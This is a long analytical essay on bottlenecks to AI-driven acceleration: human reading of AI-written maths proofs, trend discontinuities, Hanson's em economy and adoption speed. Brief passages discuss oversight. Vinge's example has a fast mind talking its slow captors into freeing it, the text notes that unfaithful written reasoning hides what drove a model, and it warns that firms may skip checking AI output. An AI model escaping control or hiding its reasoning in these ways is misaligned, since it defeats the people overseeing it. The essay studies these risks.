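A machine that thinks 10,000 times faster than people will speed up a project by a factor of less than 10,000 if the work includes anything besides thinking. In 1967, the computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the same point about computers with several processors. By what is now called Amdahl's law, if a fraction p of a project goes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster.

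Suppose a ten-month project consists of nine months of thinking and one month of waiting for experiments. If the thinking goes ten times faster, the project takes 1.9 months, which is about five times faster. If the thinking takes no time at all, the project still takes a month, so it is only ten times faster. This is the limit in Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. A shortage of computing power for experiments limits AI research in the same way.

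In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, Gwern Branwen considers a chamber from a Japanese cartoon in which people live 365 times faster than everyone else. Its door opens once a day, which is once a year for those inside. Branwen finds surprisingly few uses for it. A company might pay programmers to spend a year there and come out a day later with a year's worth of improvements, but somebody would still have to test these in the real world. Nobody could run a clinical trial from inside. A researcher who forgot a document might wait up to a year for it, and a team pursuing a bad idea would have no outsider to tell them so. The people inside would also age a year for every day that passed outside.

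Branwen then argues that a human mind running on a computer would escape most of these problems. It could use the internet, though a page that loaded in one second would seem to take six minutes. While it waited, it could switch tasks or slow itself down. It would not need a year's supply of food, and it could earn a dozen doctorates without aging. He suspects that people who see little value in faster thinking are imagining the sealed chamber.

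He is right that the chamber is a poor model of AI. These advantages let a fast mind work on more projects at once, but they don't make any experiment finish sooner. At 10,000 times human speed, the nine months of thinking in the example take about 40 minutes. Each project still takes a month, the limit set by Amdahl's law, but the machine could start more than 13,000 of them in a year if it had enough laboratories.

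The human part of the work doesn't speed up either. In a footnote, Branwen observes that as a person's software gets faster, the person's share of the total time approaches 100 percent. Suppose a 100-hour job consists of 80 hours of thinking, 10 of experiments and 10 of a person checking the work. Before AI, skipping the check would have saved a tenth of the time. Once the thinking is almost instant, the job takes about 20 hours, and skipping the check saves half. A company under pressure from competitors would then have a much stronger reason to stop checking what its machines produce, even though checking takes no longer than before.

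### Where reading already holds up the work

Pure mathematics needs no experiments, so reading is the main part that stays slow. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and an average result took as much computing power as ChatGPT Pro uses in about three hours of thinking.

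If a specialist needed two working weeks to understand each family, all 372 would take about 15 working years. Thousands of mathematicians could easily share that work if each could read any of the papers, but most papers have only a few qualified readers. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) also quotes Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut, who found it overwhelming just to go through the roughly 40-page list of summaries.

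A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one also affected the other two. It revised 14 more. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42 percent of the main results have a proof that a computer can check. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

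Poor writing makes a paper even slower to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin".

A smaller case shows how much of the difficulty can come from the presentation. In *Even more on AI and math*, a computer scientist describes an open problem he posed in 2015. In 2026 a colleague gave it to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which found a proof of more than seven pages in a little under an hour. Although the problem was in his own research area, he had trouble seeing the idea behind the proof or keeping all its notation in his head. He decided it would be easier to prove the result himself, and eventually did so in two pages, with a slightly stronger conclusion. Knowing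 which way the answer went helped him. But the work took long enough to put him behind on other things, and he had posed several variants of the problem that AI might solve next.

His proof was short and used methods close to those of his earlier papers, so the result itself was within his abilities. The AI's version was slow to read because of how it was written. An AI that explained its results better might therefore lower k a lot without thinking more slowly.

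Longer proofs take longer to absorb, however many people read them. On 8 September, OpenAI announced its solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that the model worked for 88 hours, and that putting the proof into a form a computer could check and verifying it took another 17. Four weeks later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the computer-checked proof did not match the one in the paper. Hansen thinks the checked version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

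By late October, mathematicians had been trying to follow the work for seven weeks, about 14 times as long as the model had taken to produce it. This ratio is not an estimate of k, because many copies of the model may have been running at once and the mathematicians were not reading day and night.

On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the proof is 1,147 pages long and that the company has withheld it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do. If careful reading takes an hour per page, one member would need about 29 working weeks to read it all. The five could divide the pages and finish in about six weeks, but then none of them would have read the whole proof.

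Software has the same problem. In 2026, programmers used AI to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, in 11 days. Its code was 535,496 lines long, or almost 49,000 lines a day. A reviewer who read 400 lines an hour for eight hours a day would need about 167 working days, so keeping up would take about 15 reviewers. A port is unusually easy to check because the old program shows what the new one should do, so tests can replace much of the reading. There is no such standard for a program that does something new.

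Events can also take much longer to understand than they took to happen. About three days of activity by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 took about six weeks to reconstruct publicly, roughly 14 times as long, although some of that time must have gone into writing and checking the reports.

These delays would grow if AI produced results faster than specialists could absorb them. If specialists can absorb 100 results a month and AI produces 120, the backlog grows by 20 every month. In an October 2026 blog post, the theoretical physicist Matt Strassler imagines tens of thousands of such papers arriving monthly and thinks this would bring the mathematical sciences to a halt. That seems too pessimistic, since nobody reads every paper now, and mathematicians could ignore most of the new ones. The greater danger is that people, or other AI systems, will build on results that nobody understands.

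### What mathematicians propose

In spring 2026, Terence Tao, a Fields medalist, had already suggested a different measure of success. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026) reports his view that generating or verifying a proof matters less than "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions". He calls the work of reaching that point "proof digestion", which includes simplifying the proof, explaining it to others and connecting it to earlier and future research.

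The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) made recommendations to AI companies on 29 September. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Ravi Vakil and Melanie Matchett Wood. The group formed after OpenAI approached some of them, but it says it is independent of any AI company and that its members are unpaid. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) has a separate category for papers "not yet understood by anybody". It recommends that companies releasing such papers have their models rewrite the proofs in the style of ordinary mathematical papers, cite earlier work and report how many comparable problems the models failed to solve. It also recommends that the companies pay for the work of understanding the results, without directing that work.

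OpenAI has followed part of this advice. It released statistics on how many problems it had tried and says it will fund workshops and conferences. But it did not publish the prompts, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that the company summarised the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 families.

Mathematicians have had little reason to do this reading, because their careers depend mainly on proving things first. On 22 and 23 October, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard to discuss how the profession should change. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends moving away from the emphasis on being first, especially when AI can supply the argument with little effort. It says turning a verified AI proof of a significant result into readable mathematics should count as an important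 contribution, and it asks for shared collections of results so people can see what others have already worked through. The organisers admit that many of the changes may mean more work for faculty, at least temporarily.

Written explanations may soon be poor evidence of understanding, since AI can write those too. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) therefore want universities to judge mathematicians more by talks, discussions and oral examinations. An anonymous researcher, writing on the blog Proofs and Prompts, goes further and would replace journals with workshops, perhaps paid for by AI companies, where people earn credit by explaining parts of an AI's proof to each other in person. The researcher claims to have solved enough open problems with AI in a month to publish ten papers in a semester, but doesn't think anyone should publish that many.

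These proposals would get more people reading and waste less of their time. But training a research mathematician takes about a decade, while a company can increase a model's output much sooner by buying more chips. Clearer writing by the AI systems could help more, because it saves time for every reader. It would not remove the limit, since even the clearest explanation takes time to absorb.

People could also slow the machines down to a pace they can follow. The Association for Human Mathematics, which has about 750 members, has urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. AGMAI asked AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that outsiders can't use. OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts a week later and announced three more major results before the end of the month.

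## Disruption or discontinuity

The last step in the argument from human-level AI to an unforeseeable future is the claim that whole societies will go through a break in their history. People who say this may mean that progress will jump far ahead of its earlier trend, or that nobody will be able to foresee or understand what comes afterwards. Either can happen without the other.

### Jumps in a measured trend

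AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it arrives. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. At the old rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years. They took five, so the machine is 95 years early. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of more than 100 years large. A jump is robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point falls well outside any plausible continuation of it.

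The researchers examined 38 trends, chosen because they seemed likely to contain jumps. Ten events produced large, robust jumps, including an Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Nuclear weapons arrived about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, weight for weight, while the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. About a third of the trends had at least one such jump, but the share among ordinary trends is probably lower.

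Whether something counts as a jump depends on what you measure. The transatlantic telegraph cable of 1858 was 2,085 years ahead of the trend in delivery speed for short messages, but it transmitted so slowly that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

Some jumps are also easy to foresee. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but their speed made no difference to Atlantic crossings until 1919, when they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The record speed for a crossing then roughly quadrupled. Anyone following the range of aeroplanes could have seen this coming. AI could jump in the same way, since a gradual rise in reliability per step can take a project with hundreds of steps from hopeless to routine.

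Smooth trends can have consequences that hardly anyone foresees. The amount of information people could send over long distances grew from 1840 to 2015 without ever jumping ahead by more than ten years' worth of progress at once. Few people in 1980 could have described what the internet would do to newspapers, shops or elections.

### Vinge's wall and two other schools

Vinge meant a discontinuity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he describes a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He wrote that science fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations kept ending in the unknowable. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

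Even Vinge thought we could make some guesses about life beyond the wall. He called a mind that only thinks faster than people "weakly superhuman", and thought the best guesses would come from considering "strong superhumanity", which is roughly a quality advantage. He guessed, for example, that minds would exchange far more information than speech or writing can carry, and would copy and merge parts of themselves.

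Yudkowsky (2007) distinguishes three schools of thought about the singularity, each with a modest core claim and a strong one:

- Accelerating Change is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when AI will arrive.
- Intelligence Explosion is the school of Good and of Yudkowsky himself. Its core claim is that minds able to improve minds create a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, until superintelligence results.
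- Event Horizon is Vinge's school. Its core claim is that minds better than ours will make the future far stranger than new gadgets could. Its strong claim is that nobody less intelligent than those minds can predict anything about it.

Yudkowsky observes that the core claims support each other but the strong claims conflict. If a curve shows what technology people will have in 2099, the future isn't unpredictable. If an intelligence explosion happens, progress will stop following the curve.

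Only the Event Horizon view depends on people being unable to understand the machines. Kurzweil's curves could continue, or Good's explosion could happen, even if a patient person could follow every thought the machines had. Whether an explosion happens depends mostly on the returns on research, which would be the same whether or not anyone was following it.

People who can't predict what a better mind will do may still be able to predict the result and understand it later. The argument for the strong Event Horizon claim is that you would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it would move. That is roughly true of individual moves, but a beginner who can't predict any of them can predict with great confidence who will win, and may understand the winning idea when somebody explains it afterwards.

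Aaronson wrote about understanding history in slow motion, which means understanding events that have already happened. His claim doesn't imply that people can foresee events, so it could be true even if events surprised them every day.

### What depends on being able to understand the machines

The quality of AI thinking may stall near the human level or become superhuman. In either case, people may or may not be able to understand it in time to act. The four resulting situations differ in how well people could forecast events, make and enforce agreements with machines, and correct mistakes.

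If AI stalls and people can follow it in practice, forecasting its effects would be like forecasting those of a very large new workforce. Economists often get such forecasts wrong, but they know which prices and incentives to look at. A court could ask why a system had refused someone a loan and decide whether the reason was good. If the law let machines own property, people and machines could also make contracts, since both sides would understand the terms. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists the rights of digital beings among the challenges societies should prepare for. Mistakes would mostly be of familiar kinds, and the main difficulty would be the number of decisions to check.

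A stalled AI could also be incomprehensible in practice, because its inner workings are foreign to people or because it is too fast. Vinge imagines being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than you. You could think for a year while they experienced about half a minute, and he has little doubt that you would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that would also set you free.

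People would have to predict such a system's behavior from its record, as insurers do with drivers. That works well until circumstances change. If a million human clerks each make a mistake in one case in a thousand, the mistakes are scattered and somebody usually notices a few. A million copies of one system could have the same average error rate and still all fail on the same day, when an unusual situation exposes a flaw they share. A court couldn't rely on the system's account of its motives, since a model's written reasoning often leaves out what influenced its answer. But lawmakers could make the owner pay for any damage, whatever the reason, as many legal systems do for dangerous animals and defective products.

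If AI became superhuman but stayed comprehensible in practice, people would often be unable to predict its discoveries, but they could still read its plans before allowing it to carry them out. Bargaining with it would be unequal, as when a layperson faces an experienced lawyer, though people could find out what they were agreeing to. They might even have better reason to trust a machine's promise than a person's, because they could inspect the program to see whether the promise was sincere, which nobody can do with a person's mind.

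Hanson has argued that sharing laws with such machines matters more than sharing values. Retired people own a lot that younger workers could take by force, but the workers have a reason not to, because they rely on the same property law in their dealings with each other. Shared law protects people from machines only as long as the machines can't easily agree on an exception that leaves people out. To defend themselves against such an exception, people would have to notice it, which takes a good deal of understanding.

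People would be worst off with a superhuman AI that they could not understand. They might correctly predict that it would achieve its goals, but not how it would do so or what else would happen in the process. They could sign an agreement with it but not tell whether the terms were fair or whether the AI was complying. Vinge thought that strict built-in rules would make such an AI less capable, so competition would favour AIs without them. Formal proofs and similar checks would help with questions precise enough to state mathematically. On other questions, people would discover a mistake only through its visible effects, perhaps too late to correct it.

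If Aaronson is right, people could in principle follow any machine's reasoning, though they might not follow it in time. This matters because when speed is the only obstacle, people can slow the machine down, make it explain itself more clearly, read a sample of its reasoning, or refuse to act on anything nobody has read. These measures take time or money, and competition will tempt people to skip them. If a machine's reasoning were beyond people at any speed, none of these measures would help, and people could only decide whether to trust it.

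### An economy of copies

Even an AI that stalled at the human level and was easy to understand could transform the economy. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2013), gave two reasons to doubt that superintelligence would come. He argued that people with high IQs don't seem to get more intelligent over time, even if they study intelligence for a living, and that self-reinforcing processes in the real world eventually level off. One reader replied that machines could have the advantages of speed and copying, and that copying would make the average machine worker nearly as good as the best one. Caplan may be right about the quality of machine intelligence, but his argument doesn't affect either advantage.

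Copies of a human-level AI could drive down pay for the work they do. If a machine accountant costs $2 an hour to run and does the same work as a person who charges $40, few clients will keep paying $40. Pay for that work will fall towards $2, except where customers want a human. Workers in rich countries receive roughly 60 percent of all income. If machines like this could do most jobs, much of that income would go to the machines' owners, even though people could easily understand the machines' reasoning.

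Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* gives the most detailed version of such an economy. The workers are emulated brains, or "ems". Employers make enormous numbers of copies of the few hundred or thousand people best suited to the work. The copies compete until their wages barely cover the cost of hardware and energy. A typical em thinks about a thousand times faster than a person, and the economy doubles roughly every month.

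Hanson bases this growth rate partly on history. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, every 900 years when they farmed, and about every 15 years since they industrialized. Farming made growth about 280 times faster, and industry made it 60 times faster again. Another change of that size would bring the doubling time down to between three weeks and three months. Two earlier transitions are very little evidence for a third, and the figures for foragers are rough guesses about population. His stronger reason is that factories can multiply machines quickly but can't make workers, which would change once workers were machines.

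In economists' standard growth model, output is Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is machines and buildings, L is labour and A is the level of technology. If K doubles and L stays the same, output rises by only 26 percent, because there aren't enough workers to use the new machines. If both double, output doubles. In an economy where machines do all the labour, investment can increase both, so output rises in proportion to the machines.

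Growth is then the share of output that people reinvest, times the yearly output of each dollar's worth of machinery, minus the share of machinery that wears out each year. If people reinvest 30 percent, each dollar of machinery produces 50 cents a year and a tenth of the machinery wears out, the economy grows by 5 percent a year. That is only a little faster than now. If machinery becomes so cheap that each dollar of it produces $2 a year, the economy grows by 50 percent a year and doubles in less than two years. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones show that if technology also keeps improving, the growth rate keeps rising.

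The model assumes a great deal:

- Machines can do every kind of work, including physical work. Human-level AI as usually defined covers only intellectual work, so it would also need capable robots.
- Energy, land and raw materials don't run short.
- People keep reinvesting and allow the machines to work.

Aghion and his co-authors emphasise that if the first assumption fails, growth may depend on the tasks that are essential but hard to improve, the same kind of bottleneck that could hold back AI research. Farming, for example, became far more productive and now makes up only about 1 percent of the American economy, so improving it further adds little to growth.

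By the same formula, Hanson's figure of output doubling every month would require machinery to produce output worth its own cost about every six weeks, even if nothing wore out and people reinvested everything. An advanced chip currently takes about three months to make, and the factory takes years to build. Ems that think a thousand times faster than people might redesign all this, but they would still have to wait for the machinery to run.

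Either kind of growth would be a jump by AI Impacts' measure. At the present rate of about 3 percent a year, the economy takes nearly 14 years to grow by half, so a year of 50 percent growth would be a moderate jump. A year of monthly doublings would equal about 280 years of growth at the present rate. But people could explain the growth using a formula from an economics textbook, and the workers in Hanson's version would think like humans.

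Governments might still be unable to keep up. Passing a law can take two years, and if the economy kept doubling every month for that long, it would be almost 17 million times as large by the time the law passed. Hanson expected AIs to be comprehensible, but he still wrote in *Aaronson on Singularity* that the emulation scenario deserved more attention than global warming or Chinese military dominance.

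### Why adoption could be slow

Narayanan and Kapoor expect none of this to happen quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. Each step has its own delays, and better AI mainly speeds up the first. Their main precedent is the electric motor. Factory owners gained little by replacing one big steam engine with one big motor. The large gains came about four decades later, after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged their factories accordingly.

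They add that adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals, banks and regulators want evidence that a system works in their own conditions. On this view, AI could become very capable in the laboratory and still take decades to change the economy, which would leave time to notice problems and respond.

The argument is convincing for AI used as a tool, but less clearly so for AI that can do a whole job. A company doesn't have to redesign itself to hire a capable new employee, who reads the manuals, asks colleagues questions and fits into the existing arrangements. A human-level AI could do the same, and could also help with the reorganisation that Narayanan and Kapoor consider slow. New companies could use AI from the start and take customers from older ones. But greater capability wouldn't remove licensing rules, liability or customers' distrust.

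Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25 percent chance that less than three years will pass between AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge jobs and AI that actually does half of them, and a 50 percent chance that less than ten years will. After personal computers became invaluable for most jobs, they took about 20 years to spread to them, but AI companies' revenue has so far grown faster than PC companies' revenue did at the same stage. Ten years, though slow by a software company's standards, would give a society very little time to find other incomes for half of its office workers.

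### A steeper slope, but no jump

AI capabilities have improved faster since about 2024. Epoch AI puts the pace on its Epoch Capabilities Index at about 14 points a year since late 2024. Before April 2024, the pace was about half that. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, which is only slightly faster than the recent trend.

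This is a change of slope. If the slower pace had continued, the index would have reached its present level about two years later, far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. That threshold is hard to meet when a trend is already steep. At the slower pace of about 8 points a year, ten years of progress would be 80 points, roughly twice the entire rise since GPT-4 in 2023. AI could therefore change very quickly without meeting the threshold.

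METR's figures are consistent with this, though limited. METR estimates the length of tasks that an AI model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In its January 2026 table, that length had doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with every six or seven months since 2019. METR later reduced some recent values by up to 20 percent. It also considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long, so it might not be able to detect a jump in the newest models.

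Earlier AI progress was also fairly smooth. According to Grace, chess programs improved so steadily between 1984 and 2018 that a four-year lead over the trend in 2008 stands out. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that made neural networks popular in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. But she also found 15 trends in which the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Faster progress is therefore not a reason to rule out jumps.

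Hanson expects AI research to advance through many small steps. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he argued that most innovation happens this way and that AI was unlikely to arrive without much warning. At the time, he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, which now looks much too long. His point about small steps has held up better, and it fits his em economy, where growth speeds up enormously once machines become good enough to replace workers.

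Companies are adopting AI much more slowly than it is improving. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. At that pace, the remaining firms would take 13 years to start using it. McKinsey found in the same month that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting that AI had any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

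Even where people use AI heavily, much of the gain can fail to reach customers. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied software development, and MIT Sloan described their findings in September 2026. AI increased coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise correspondingly. Amdahl's law could explain the gap between coding and releases. If programmers wrote code 2.8 times as fast, and writing code was a little over a third of the work behind a release, releases would increase by about 30 percent. Some of the extra activity may also have been of little use.

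These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's description of the present, but they are a weak test of what human-level AI would do, because they come from systems that mostly assist people. Hanson's model also implies modest growth until machines can replace workers. In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested a clearer sign of gradual change, which is that the world economy should double within four years before it ever doubles within one. Doubling in four years means growing 19 percent a year, more than six times the present rate.

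### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. For the edition it published in September 2026, it wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal in 2023. The researchers answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a response rate of 10 percent and 1,580 usable responses. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies because those companies now publish less.

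Respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, compared with 2047 in the previous edition. But when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Both questions were about when automation would be possible, so the time needed for adoption shouldn't explain the 56-year gap. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply, they could presumably do every job. The researchers who ran the survey say it isn't clear why the gap is so large, and it is a good reason not to rely heavily on either date.

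AI Impacts has also asked respondents about the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports on the 2023 edition with 2,778 respondents, found that a majority put the chance that this argument was broadly correct at about even or higher, as in earlier editions. A respondent could agree with the argument and still expect AI to stop improving in quality, since enough fast copies might also cause such an acceleration.

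*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, who were divided on whether AI that builds better AI would lead to an intelligence explosion. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AI's effects on society to be comparable to those of a "technology of the century" by 2040. That would be a very large disruption, but of a kind people have been through before. Aaronson thought in 2024 that language models might be as transformative as the internet even if progress soon fizzled out. If AI went on to surpass people, he thought it might change human life as much as the last 20,000 years had.

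The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in early October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3 percent thought artificial general intelligence already existed and 5.9 percent thought superintelligence did. General intelligence here means a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 52 percent said it would take a fundamental breakthrough, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* gives the figure for superintelligence as 69.6 percent. The poll is small, but if the same people answered both questions, at least one in six thought that getting from the human level to superintelligence would take a breakthrough but did not say the same of reaching the human level.
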